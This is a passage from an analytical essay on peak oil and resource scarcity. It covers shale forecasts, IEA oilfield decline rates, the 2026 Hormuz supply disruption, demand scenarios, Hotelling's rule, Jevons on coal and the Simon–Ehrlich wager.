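| EIA forecast | US crude output in 2027 (million barrels a day) | Oil price assumed |
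|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 14.0, a peak | not compared here |
| January 2026 | 13.3 | $50 for American crude |
| April 2026 | 13.62, a peak | below $70 for Brent |
| October 2026 | 14.3 | $84 for Brent |

Between January and October, the forecast for American oil output in 2027 rose by a million barrels a day, although nobody had found a new shale formation. The assumed oil price had risen by roughly $30 because of the war. Forecasts of when shale will peak therefore depend largely on the assumed oil price, at least over a few years.

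The April 2026 figure comes from Reuters' *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast* (2026). By the EIA's revised count, production had already exceeded that supposed peak in 2025. The forecast is part of the agency's newest long-range outlook, *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). In most of its cases, output declines slightly in the early 2030s as companies use up the best drilling sites, recovers around 2040 as prices rise, and ends at 12.4 to 12.7 million barrels a day in 2050. The agency calls these projections rather than predictions, and they don't account for the war.

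The EIA's range of projections is much wider when it varies the amount of oil it assumes each well will yield. If each well eventually yields 50 percent more than in the baseline, national output reaches 18.7 million barrels a day in 2050. In the opposite case, it falls to 6.4 million. The narrow range in the other cases therefore understates the uncertainty.

Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, said in March 2026 that American shale oil production had "probably" reached a plateau over the previous six to 12 months, but that high prices might restart growth. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026), which reports his remarks, also quotes Ann Bluntzer of the Hamm Institute for American Energy, who points out that a plateau can have financial causes. Chevron had decided to hold its Permian production at about 1 million barrels a day and collect the cash. Growth did resume, and national output set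 a record of 14.013 million barrels a day in the week to November 6, according to ПРАЙМ's *Добыча нефти в США обновила исторический максимум* (2026), a Russian news report.

Producers have still responded weakly to very high prices. Brent is likely to average $96 in 2026, up from $69 in 2025, yet the EIA expects annual output to grow by only about 0.2 million barrels a day. *USA:s skifferboom kan vara över* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that growth was 1.1 million in 2023 and that the consultancy Enverus expects 0.37 million in 2027. Devon and ConocoPhillips plan to invest less next year. *Trump and an oil shock aren’t enough for Texan drillers* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that one Permian chief executive equated drilling as much as possible with "economic suicide".

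Companies may be holding back to protect their profits, or they may be running out of good sites. Brackett reports that well productivity has stalled since 2021, which suggests that good sites are running out. But executives who expect the war premium to vanish would be cautious even if they had good sites. Enverus expects Permian output to peak in 2033 at about 7.5 million barrels a day, and thinks sustaining that level would require oil prices of $80 to $100.

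Better recovery could also prove this forecast wrong. Chevron is treating wells with surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help oil detach from the rock, and one of its managers says they raise productivity by up to 20 percent. If producers recover 10 percent of the oil in place, a 20 percent gain over a well's whole life would raise recovery to 12 percent. Brackett says of attempts to forecast the downturn, "We've been wrong every time", and expects more surprises.

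### Did shale refute the peak or postpone it?

American oil output in 2025 was 43 percent above its 1970 level, so anyone who predicted that it would never regain that level was wrong. Shale started a second production cycle, as the seismograph had in Illinois. It did not postpone the 1970 peak, which had come decades earlier.

Hubbert's forecast covered only oil produced with the techniques of 1956, and American output from sources other than shale did keep declining, to less than half the 1970 level. Even without Alaska, this non-shale output was about 1.3 billion barrels in 2025, three times the amount for that year on the logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels. Much of the difference comes from deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico, which also depend on techniques that did not exist in 1956.

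Shale output will also peak, because the amount of oil in the rock is finite. By the end of 2025 the United States had produced about 258 billion barrels of oil. If output stays near the EIA's middle range until 2050, the total will reach roughly 375 billion, almost twice Hubbert's higher estimate, and the country will still be producing more than 12 million barrels a day.

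## What limits oil supply today?

According to Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*, the world will produce about 4.8 million fewer barrels of oil a day in 2026 than in 2025. American output has kept growing, but the war with Iran has stopped much of the Persian Gulf's oil from reaching its buyers. Output can also fall because oilfields are emptying or because people want less oil. Peak oil theory is about emptying fields, so a fall in output supports it only if they are the cause.

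### Depletion, falling demand or disruption?

Ordinary supply and demand suggests a test, because each cause should have different effects on prices and investment.

| Cause of the fall | Oil price | Investment | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Rises and stays high | High, but yields less oil per dollar | Little |
| Falling demand | Falls | Falls too | Plenty, until companies close wells |
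| Disruption | Jumps, then drops when supply returns | Changes little unless the disruption lasts | Working wells that cannot deliver |

Record drilling at very high prices barely changed oil output in the 48 contiguous American states in 1981, which fits the depletion pattern. The price drop in 2020, when people stopped travelling during the pandemic, fits the pattern for falling demand.

Oil prices can rise for reasons other than depletion. A cartel raises the price when it holds back oil, although analysts can detect this from its idle wells. The cause would be harder to identify if oil companies expected demand to fall and cut their investment too early. Output would then drop faster than demand, and the price would rise as it does under depletion. An analyst could distinguish this from depletion only by checking whether investment had fallen before output did.

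### How fast oilfields decline

The best recent evidence on depletion comes from the IEA's 2025 study of production records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields. The agency distinguished two rates of decline. The observed rate is how fast output has fallen in fields past their peak, including the effect of whatever companies spent to slow the fall, for example by drilling extra wells between the old ones or pumping in water to push the oil out. The natural rate is an estimate of how fast output would fall if all that spending stopped.

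The observed decline rate averages 5.6 percent a year for conventional oil but varies widely. The table also shows how long output takes to halve at each rate.

| Conventional oilfields past their peak | Observed decline per year | Years until output halves |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 1.8% | 38 |
| Supergiant fields | 2.7% | 25 |
| Onshore fields | 4.2% | 16 |
| World average | 5.6% | 12 |
| Europe | 9.7% | 7 |
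| Deep offshore fields | 10.3% | 6 |
| Small fields | over 11.6% | under 6 |

The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world oil output would fall by an average of 8 percent a year over the next decade, or about 5.5 million barrels a day each year. After ten years, output would be less than half what it is now. The advanced economies would lose 65 percent of their oil production, partly because shale wells decline so quickly, while the Middle East and Russia would lose 45 percent.

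These figures show the effect of investment and do not forecast a peak. The industry was on course to spend about $570 billion on oil and gas production in 2025, and the IEA expects output to keep growing modestly if spending stays at that level. Anyone using the 8 percent as a forecast would have to explain why companies would stop investing while customers still wanted the oil.

The study shows that nearly 90 percent of the industry's investment since 2019 has gone to replacing output lost to depletion. Holding production steady costs about $500 billion a year, according to *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’* (Evans, 2025), so cutting investment by about an eighth from its 2025 total would end production growth.

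Replacing lost output has also become harder. In 2010 a halt to investment would have reduced world output by 3.9 million barrels a day each year, compared with 5.5 million now. World output has grown by roughly a fifth since then, which explains about half of the increase. The rest comes from greater reliance on shale, deepwater fields and natural gas liquids, whose output declines faster. If replacing lost output ever cost more than buyers would pay, production would fall for the reason Hubbert gave, but the study does not show that this is close.

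The IEA also estimated that, even with continued spending on existing fields, holding oil output at its present level until 2050 would require new conventional fields to supply more than 45 million barrels a day by then. Companies have already found about 230 billion barrels that they have not yet approved for development, and these could supply around 28 million of that. The other 18 million would have to come from new discoveries of 10 billion barrels a year.

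That is slightly more than explorers have found annually in recent years, so the target looks demanding but achievable. Timing may be a bigger obstacle than quantity. Companies have recently taken about eight years to appraise and approve a discovery and another six to build the production facilities. At that pace, a field discovered after 2036 would not start producing by 2050.

### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

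The shortage of 2026 has a different cause, the war of the United States and Israel with Iran, which began in late February. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day, or about a fifth of the world's oil, left the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Few tankers could get through once the fighting began, and by May Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day of production, Zawya reported.

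Supply recovered quickly whenever ships could move. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, it rose by 4.1 million barrels a day in June, during a ceasefire, but fighting resumed in early July. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Since then, exporters have sent more oil by pipeline, and some tankers have crossed the Strait of Hormuz with their tracking signals switched off. By October, 11.8 million barrels a day were passing through the strait, and world supply was only 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

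The table gives annual averages from the IEA's November *Oil Market Report*, using figures from Waters and Xinhua's Chinese service. The 2025 row and the balances are calculated from the reported totals and yearly changes.

| Million barrels a day | Supply | Demand | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 106.3 | 105.0 | +1.3 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 101.5 | 102.3 | −0.8 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 108.1 | 104.3 | +3.8 |

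Lower demand offset much of the loss. The world used 5 million barrels a day less in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 3.8 million less in the third, because prices were high and some fuels were unavailable. Governments and companies also drew down their stocks by 462 million barrels, or about 1.9 million a day, between the start of the war and the end of October. Crude exports from the Atlantic Basin, which includes the United States and Brazil, also grew by 3.5 million barrels a day between February and May, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*.

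The shortage was still severe. *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (Blum, 2026) reports that fuel prices reached record highs and the American emergency reserve fell to its lowest level in 44 years. Brent crude still cost $95.71 a barrel on November 13, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). Diesel has remained scarce even though crude is recovering, because the Gulf is exporting less diesel and attacks on Russian facilities have cut Russia's supplies. Motorists and farmers can therefore run short of fuel even when the world has enough crude.

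By the test above, the wartime loss of Gulf oil is a disruption. Two months before the war, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) implied that supply would exceed demand by an average of 3.7 million barrels a day through 2026. The war has kept 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil off the market, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. That is less than 0.2 percent of the reserves that OPEC reports, and the oil that producers shut in is still in the ground. Iraq pumped 4.6 million barrels a day in October, more than in any month since September 2019. Its fields could not have produced that much if they had been running dry.

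These facts count against the view that the crisis vindicates the peak oil movement. A more defensible argument is that geology made the world more vulnerable to the war. Middle Eastern fields decline more slowly than those elsewhere, so importers tend to become more dependent on the Gulf as their own fields age. But shale has so far worked against this tendency by adding about 10 million barrels a day outside the region.

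The surplus forecast for 2027 is uncertain because renewed attacks on shipping could prevent Gulf producers from restoring the 5.3 million barrels a day that the IEA expects. The IEA has also revised its forecasts substantially during the war. In May it expected world demand to fall by 0.42 million barrels a day in 2026, but it now expects a fall of 2.7 million. Its June figures implied a 2027 surplus of 5.05 million barrels a day, according to Zawya, over a million more than its current figures imply.

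### Will demand peak before 2050?

"Peak oil" now often means a peak in demand. The IEA's 2025 outlook brought back a scenario in which demand keeps growing until 2050, alongside others in which it does not. CleanTechnica's *Peak Oil Is Not Dead* (2025) criticizes headlines that presented this as the agency scrapping peak oil.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, keeps the same main scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, points out that this in effect assumes governments abandon all their other plans. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet introduced. A third scenario shows what reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require.

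Evans reports that the IEA's main scenarios changed little after the Hormuz crisis. The agency dealt with the war mostly in a new Additional Response Case, in which importing countries electrify and improve energy efficiency faster to protect themselves from another cutoff.

The table's projections for Current Policies and OPEC come from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) and predate the war.

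| Oil demand (million barrels a day) | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, Additional Response Case (2026) | 97 | 85 |
| IEA, Stated Policies (2026) | just over 101 | not compared here |
| IEA, Current Policies (2025) | 105 | 113 |
| OPEC (2025) | not compared here | 123 |

The outlook uses a narrower definition of oil than the IEA's monthly report does. It puts 2024 demand at 100 million barrels a day, about the same as demand in 2035 in the Stated Policies Scenario. In the 2025 edition, demand in this scenario levelled off around 2030, and Blum describes the new edition as projecting a peak by that year.

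Much of the disagreement is about cars. In the 2025 edition's Stated Policies Scenario, electric vehicles make up more than half of new car sales from around 2035, according to Offshore Technology. Under Current Policies, their share stops growing after 2035. In the Additional Response Case, electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels a day of oil demand, which is more than American shale now produces.

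OPEC's projection isn't absurd, although its members would like importers to believe that demand will last. If the IEA is right about 2027, demand would have to grow by about 0.8 million barrels a day each year to reach 123 million in 2050. It grew by about 1.1 million a year between 2007 and 2025, but for most of that period few drivers had a practical alternative to petrol and diesel. The IEA now says that electric vehicles and more efficient engines are slowing the recovery in road fuel use, and its forecast for oil demand in 2027 is below actual demand in 2025.

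The agency's own record is another reason for caution. In 2024 all three of its scenarios showed demand peaking before 2030. A year later it reinstated the Current Policies scenario and raised its Stated Policies figure for 2035 by 1.3 million barrels a day, as S&P Global reported. The Trump administration had attacked the IEA for forecasting a peak, but the agency said it revived the older scenario partly because the pandemic's distortions had ended. Current Policies still looks like the less likely scenario, because the war has given importers a strong new reason to use less oil. A peak around 2030 is plausible, but a long plateau would fit the evidence almost as well.

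### What a peak from electric cars would mean

Hubbert expected nuclear power to take over because oil was declining, but electric cars could cause the decline themselves by reducing demand for oil. In that case, the total amount of oil recovered would depend on how long people kept buying it, and nobody could predict the date of the peak from an estimate of the oil in the ground.

A peak caused by falling demand could make some old forecasts look right by accident. The UK Energy Research Centre, for example, forecast that physical depletion would likely cause conventional oil production to peak before 2030. If production falls in 2029 because drivers have stopped buying petrol, that forecast will have failed in the same way as Jevons's warning about coal.

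The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario already had oil demand levelling off around 2030 in its 2025 edition, when Brent averaged $69 and the agency expected a growing surplus. This weakens the argument that depletion is still driving the shift to electric cars by making oil expensive. The war has since strengthened the case for electric cars, but it raised prices by blocking oil, not by using it up.

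This argument depends little on the quantity of proved reserves. If crude keeps roughly its present share of total liquids, the world would use about 640 billion barrels of it by 2050 in the Additional Response Case and about 740 billion in OPEC's projection. Even at the higher figure, more than 800 billion barrels of today's reported reserves would remain without any new discoveries. This doesn't guarantee cheap oil, because some of those reserves are doubtful or very expensive to produce.

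The amount of exploration the world needs depends heavily on demand. In the Additional Response Case, demand in 2050 is 15 million barrels a day lower than in 2024, which cuts the supply needed from new conventional fields from about 45 million barrels a day to 30 million. Fields that companies have already found could provide nearly all of that. In OPEC's projection, demand grows by about 18 million barrels a day. Explorers would then have to find roughly twice as much oil each year as the IEA estimates is needed to keep output level, unless shale or better recovery filled the gap.

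Companies would still need to invest if demand fell. Between 2035 and 2050, demand in the Additional Response Case shrinks by 0.9 percent a year, while output from ageing conventional fields falls by 5.6 percent a year even with continued spending. Companies that prepared for a demand peak by abandoning their fields could cause a shortage.

New fields would be unnecessary only if demand fell much faster. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, companies don't need to approve any new conventional projects with long lead times, though they still invest in existing ones. By 2050, they have also closed wells that could have produced about 8 million barrels a day, because there is no demand for that oil.

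## Do prices and substitutes prevent scarcity?

Electric cars could end the growth in oil demand while most of the world's oil is still in the ground. Economists who doubt scarcity forecasts think many resources lose their importance this way. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to look for more of it, extract more from known deposits, use less and switch to something else. Over a decade or more, this has usually worked for metals and fuels. It has not made all of them cheaper, and it gives little protection to things nobody owns or sells.

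### What makes something a resource?

In *World Resources and Industries* (1933), the economist Erich Zimmermann argued that a substance becomes a resource only when people learn how to use it. Uranium had no wide commercial use before the atomic age, but miners produced $6.65 billion worth of it in 2011 (Jacks, *From Boom to Bust*, 2017). Resources can also lose their value, as Chile's saltpetre largely did once chemists could make nitrogen fertiliser from the air.

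At a United Nations conference in 1949, the geologist A. I. Levorsen said that an undiscovered oil pool exists at best as an idea in a geologist's mind, and he expected estimates to grow as ideas improved. According to Deming, Hubbert called this metaphysical and replied that opinions do not change how much oil there is. Hubbert was right about the amount of oil in the rock, but his curve depended on how much of it people would extract, which depends on what they know. Levorsen's estimate of 1,500 billion barrels still to be discovered has also held up better than Hubbert's later estimate that the world would ever recover only 1,250 billion barrels in total.

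Morris Adelman, an oil economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also thought of reserves as an inventory, and he judged scarcity by the cost of restocking it. If finding and developing another barrel costs more every year, oil is becoming scarcer, however much remains underground. If that cost ever exceeds what buyers will pay, companies will stop developing new oil and leave the rest in the ground, so nobody will pump the last barrel. Observers can measure this cost, unlike ultimate recovery. But it reflects only present conditions, and a company may restock cheaply until its good prospects run out.

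Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* summarises his view that people respond to a price spike by consuming less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. Most economists would agree with that, but Simon also expected the price to end up lower than before the spike, because the inventions outlast the shortage. He thought a larger population would speed this up by producing more inventors, which is why he called people the ultimate resource. He even denied that copper is finite in any useful sense. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying telephone calls, and glass fibre now carries most long-distance calls.

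### Hotelling's rule

Simon expected prices to fall, but the standard theory of exhaustible resources predicts that part of the price will rise. The economist Harold Hotelling set it out in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). The owner of an oilfield can sell a barrel now and put the profit in the bank, or leave the barrel in the ground. If the profit per barrel is growing more slowly than money in the bank, every owner will want to sell now, which lowers today's price. If it is growing faster, every owner will wait. Owners are willing to sell some oil every year only if the price minus the extraction cost rises at the rate of interest:

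P_t − c = (P_0 − c)(1 + r)^t.

Here P_0 is today's price, P_t the price after t years, c the extraction cost (held constant) and r the interest rate.

Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $20 to extract, and the interest rate is 5 percent. At that rate, the net price of $40 doubles in about 14 years, bringing the selling price to $100. If a substitute is available at $100, nobody will pay more than that for oil, so owners will want to have sold their last barrel by then. Now suppose explorers find enough oil to last twice as long at the same rate of use. The net price must still reach $80 when the oil runs out, but that is now 28 years away, so it has to start at $20.

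| How long the oil lasts | Price today | After 14 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | $60 | $100, oil gone | substitute in use |
| 28 years | $40 | $60 | $100, oil gone |

A discovery therefore lowers the price at once, and so does a cheaper substitute. If the substitute cost $60 instead of $100, today's price would also be $40 without the discovery. A long series of such surprises could make prices fall for a century, even though under the rule they should rise between surprises.

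Most studies of market prices have not found the steady rise that a simple reading of the rule suggests. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) reports that Barnett and Morse's *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) concluded that resources did not become scarcer in the United States between 1870 and 1957. But market prices are a poor test of the rule, which applies only to the net price, meaning the market price minus the extraction cost. If a metal sells for $60 and costs $55 to extract, its net price is $5, which grows to about $13 after 20 years at 5 percent. If better machinery cuts the extraction cost by 1 percent a year over the same period, to $45, the metal will sell for $58, less than before, even though its net price has followed the rule exactly.

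If owners earn as much by waiting as by selling, a barrel in the ground should be worth today's net price. Merton Miller and Charles Upton found in 1985 that the stock-market values of American oil and gas companies roughly fitted this prediction, but Adelman and others later found that buyers of oil reserves paid considerably less than that.

Prices also reflect only what owners know. The economist Richard Norgaard argued in 1990 that if owners know how scarce a resource is, researchers can ask them, and if they don't know, the price reflects their ignorance. A low price is good evidence that traders expect a resource to be plentiful, but weaker evidence that it will be.

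### Jevons and British coal

Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865) shows how a careful forecaster can underestimate substitutes. British coal use had been growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, annual use would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961, and total use by 1970 would exceed the roughly 80 billion tons that geologists thought miners could reach. Jevons concluded that deeper mines would make coal too expensive for this growth to last a century, and that countries with cheaper coal would take over Britain's industrial lead. He rejected petroleum as a substitute because he thought its supply was more limited than coal's.

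British output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, whereas growth of 3.5 percent a year would have brought it to about 500 million. Some of Jevons's reasoning was sound. Output per miner had been falling since the 1880s, partly because the best seams were gone, and the United States did overtake Britain. After 1913, however, British mines mainly lacked buyers. Ships switched to oil, foreign customers found other suppliers, and homes and power stations later switched to gas. Britain closed its last deep coal mine in 2015 and its last coal-fired power station in 2024. By then it had mined well under half of the coal in the estimate Jevons used. British income per person has more than quadrupled since 1913.

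High coal prices explain only part of the shift away from coal. Shipowners liked oil because it took up less room and needed no stokers, and British governments later passed clean-air laws and taxed carbon. The substitutes would probably have come even if coal had stayed cheap. Anthracite mining in Pennsylvania had a similar history. Deming reports that its output closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. But output fell because demand fell, and coal remains in the ground.

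Jevons was more perceptive about efficiency. He saw that more efficient steam engines had made coal power cheaper, so people found new uses for it and burned more coal in total. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

### Oil after 1973

The oil shocks of the 1970s are a better test of the price argument, because prices rose first. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled again in 1979–80. Power companies could replace oil most easily, since coal, gas and uranium can all make steam. Oil supplied about a quarter of the world's electricity in 1973 and supplies less than 3 percent now. In the United States, its share fell from 17 percent to 4 percent in 12 years.

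Factories also switched fuels or used less. American oil consumption fell by about 9 percent between 1973 and 1985 while the economy grew by about 40 percent, so oil use per unit of output fell by roughly 35 percent. World oil use has grown by about 85 percent since 1973, but economic output has roughly quadrupled, so oil use per unit of output has fallen by more than half. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992), in *International perspective on mineral resources*, noted that people had also saved large amounts of raw materials over the previous 15 years, compared with earlier forecasts.

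High prices also funded new oil production in the North Sea and Alaska, and later helped fund shale. OPEC's members tried to keep the price up by cutting their output by roughly half between 1979 and 1985. The price collapsed when Saudi Arabia stopped restricting its output.

Government policies also helped reduce oil use. American law required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of their new cars by 1985, and the French government ordered a fleet of nuclear power stations. But American price controls kept domestic oil below the market price until 1981, which weakened the incentive to save it.

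Drivers and airlines had no practical alternative to oil, and transport's share of world oil use rose from under half to almost two-thirds. After inflation, the average annual oil price also stayed above its pre-1973 level, even in 1998, the cheapest year in decades. The history of oil therefore fits the ordinary economic argument well, but not Simon's prediction that prices end up lower than before.

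### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 Simon publicly offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments would not rise in the long run. His opponents could choose the materials and any period longer than a year. Paul Ehrlich accepted, along with John Holdren and John Harte, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting on September 29, 1980. Simon reduced the stake to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the money.

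The two sides worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, describe the bet as a short sale, in which a trader profits when a price falls. The price of a metal cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

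The world's population grew from 4.4 to 5.3 billion during the decade. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) reports that the metals nevertheless cost $1,003.93 in 1990, almost exactly what they had cost ten years earlier. If their price had kept pace with inflation of about 58 percent, they would have cost $1,580. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque in the post for the difference, $576.07, signed by Anne Ehrlich. Kestenbaum (2014) reports that it came without a note.

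After inflation, the basket was 36 percent cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the $576 as a fall from the original $1,000, but the $576 is in 1990 dollars and equals about $365 in 1980 dollars. The article compares average prices for the two years and finds that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by about 20 percent. Nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper, and would have been more expensive if the bet had ended a year earlier.

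A book chapter published by O'Reilly attributes each of the five price declines to a technical advance that provided a substitute or increased supply, but tin and tungsten also fell for other reasons. The International Tin Council, a group of governments, had been holding up the price of tin by buying it, and the price collapsed when the council ran out of money in 1985. Large exports from China lowered the price of tungsten. Tin and tungsten account for roughly two-thirds of Simon's winnings, so a large part of what he won is weak evidence of human ingenuity.

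### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. The data therefore contain only about ten separate tests, and a six-to-four split in ten tests could easily be chance. The average gain also depends heavily on a single boom. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009), an earlier version of the study that stopped at 2007, reported an average of 10.5 percent over 98 bets. Adding the 1998 to 2008 bet raised the average to 12.8 percent, which implies that the basket's real price more than tripled over those ten years.

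Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who admire Simon, repeated the exercise for Human Progress with data up to 2019 and reached the opposite result. They divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American manual workers to get a "time price", the hours of work needed to buy them. They then dropped years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have been void if the country had been at war in late September 1990.

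| Version of the bet | Number of bets | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, adjusted for inflation (Kiel and colleagues) | 99 | 38.4% |
| Twenty-five years, adjusted for inflation (Kiel and colleagues) | 84 | 40.5% |
| Ten years, time prices (Human Progress) | 110 | 54.2% |
| Ten years, time prices, war years removed (Human Progress) | 73 | 69.9% |

The last row is the least convincing because Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, and it overlaps with the 2000s metals boom, Ehrlich's best period.

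Time prices also depend on wages. Between 1900 and 2019 the basket's dollar price rose about thirtyfold and hourly pay about 236-fold, so its time price fell by 87 percent. Consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so metals were about as expensive relative to other goods in 2019 as in 1900. Almost the entire fall in their time price came from higher wages. People can afford far more metal than their great-grandparents could, but they can also afford more of most other things, because the whole economy has become more productive.

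Stable prices are still impressive, because the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. Our World in Data concludes that this history supports Simon more than Ehrlich. That is fair on the question of exhaustion, since Ehrlich expected growing demand to make metals much more expensive. But the history does not support Simon's prediction that metals would keep getting cheaper compared with other goods.

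### Commodity prices since 1850

Ten years is also short compared with the cycles in commodity prices. Jacks studied the inflation-adjusted prices of 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015 and separated each series into a trend, cycles lasting 20 to 70 years, and shorter booms and busts. The cycles begin when large countries industrialise and demand exceeds the capacity of mines and wells. Prices can stay high for a decade or more until new supply catches up. In Jacks's overall index, one cycle ran from 1965 to 1996 and the next began straight away. Ehrlich made his bet after many prices had peaked in the 1970s. The 1998–2008 period, which would have favoured him, fell in the next upswing.

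Apart from cyclical swings, real commodity prices rose by 34 percent between 1950 and 2015, or 0.45 percent a year. Crops, such as grain and cotton, became cheaper, while oil, natural gas and precious metals became more expensive. Among other metals, the prices of copper, nickel and chromium rose, while those of aluminium, iron ore and lead fell.

The overall price trend depends on which commodities an index includes and how it weights them. Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, so oil alone makes up about a quarter of the index. Regulators in Texas largely set the price of oil before 1973, and OPEC has influenced it since, so it reflects more than geology. Without energy, the rise in mineral prices is much smaller. An earlier study by Cashin and McDermott found that prices had fallen by about 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century, but it covered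 only 18 commodities and left out energy. Kirchner updated Jacks's index to 2024 and found it below its 1980 level, although copper and chromium prices were above their 1980 levels.

Falling prices don't prove that resources are abundant. Clayton explains in *Three Graphs Resource Pessimists Don't Want You to See* that as people grow richer, they spend most of the extra money on manufactured goods, so raw materials tend to become relatively cheaper. Cheaper transport has also lowered commodity prices more than other prices.

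Long-run price data count most heavily against forecasts of food shortage, since crops have become steadily cheaper as the population has multiplied. The data are weaker evidence against forecasts of expensive oil.

### The Simon Abundance Index

Tupy and Pooley also produce an index named after Simon, which stood at 100 in 1980 and 636.4 in 2025, according to Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026). They calculate time prices for 50 commodities, using average hourly incomes in 42 countries. These prices have fallen by an average of 70.9 percent, so an hour of work buys 1/(1 − 0.709) = 3.44 times as much as in 1980. They then multiply by the growth of the world's population:

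3.44 × 1.85 × 100 = 636.4.

The index multiplies abundance per person by population, which is hard to defend in a measure of how well supplied people are. If the population had grown by 85 percent while each person could afford 40 percent less, the index would still have risen from 100 to 111. The index's publishers misread it when they conclude that the planet is more than six times better supplied "per capita", since their figure per person is 3.44.

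The objection about wages also applies to the 3.44. A commodity counts as more abundant than in 1980 if incomes have grown faster than its price, even if that price has outpaced inflation. All 50 commodities meet this test. A questioner in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?* objects that average incomes include those of the rich. Prices can therefore fall relative to average income without the poor being able to buy more. Starting in 1980 also raises the figure, because prices were then near the top of a cycle.

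Multiplying by population also hides a recent decline. The index was 700.8 in 2020, when the population was smaller, which implies that an average hour of work bought about 13 percent less in 2025 than in 2020.

### Oil at $200 a barrel

In 2005 the journalist John Tierney, a friend of Simon's, looked for someone to bet against and found Matthew Simmons, the banker who had warned about Saudi oilfields. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel. Simmons bet $5,000 that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Simon's widow, Rita, took half of Tierney's side of the bet.

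The price of oil more than doubled by the summer of 2008, and Simmons remained confident even after the financial crisis brought it below $50. Tierney reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010) that the average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons died in August 2010, and his colleagues conceded the bet.

Oil rose by about 9 percent after inflation, so Simmons was right about the direction and would have won an even-money bet on it. Tierney won because the threshold was so high that even the high prices of the next three years stayed far below it. Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005) questioned at the time whether $5,000 meant much to a rich banker, who could have bet millions on the same forecast in the oil market.

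### Where prices give no protection

All these bets concerned goods with a market price. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises as carbon dioxide builds up in it. Even the price of a metal can leave out the environmental damage from mining and refining. In a column on the Simon–Ehrlich bet, Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, thought both sides' explanations of the result were partly right but complained that figures for this damage were hard to find (Meadows 1991). Where anyone can take a resource for free, a higher price can speed up its depletion, as in fisheries that collapsed while fish sold well.

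In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet Simon $1,000 on each of a list of environmental trends. According to Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, they predicted, for example, that 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994 and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004. Both predictions came true. Others had less clear outcomes, and Kirchner describes the overall results as mixed.

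Simon refused because the list did not measure human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes him comparing his position to predicting better performances at the next Olympics. The distinction is reasonable, since people can live longer in a warmer world. But it also means we can learn nothing from Simon's famous victory about resources without a price.

When a material has no substitute, higher prices can only stretch the supply. In the case of phosphate, they encourage farmers to waste less and cities to recover phosphate from sewage.

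Even where substitutes exist, people need time to adopt them. Suppose that in the first months a 1 percent rise in the oil price reduces consumption by only 0.05 percent, because people keep the cars and boilers they have. A 5 percent loss of supply would then push the price to about 2.8 times its former level. If consumers respond six times as strongly after several years, a 19 percent rise would be enough to reduce consumption by the same 5 percent. Hirsch and colleagues estimate that Americans take 10 to 15 years to replace half their cars, which gives an idea of how long the period of high prices can last.

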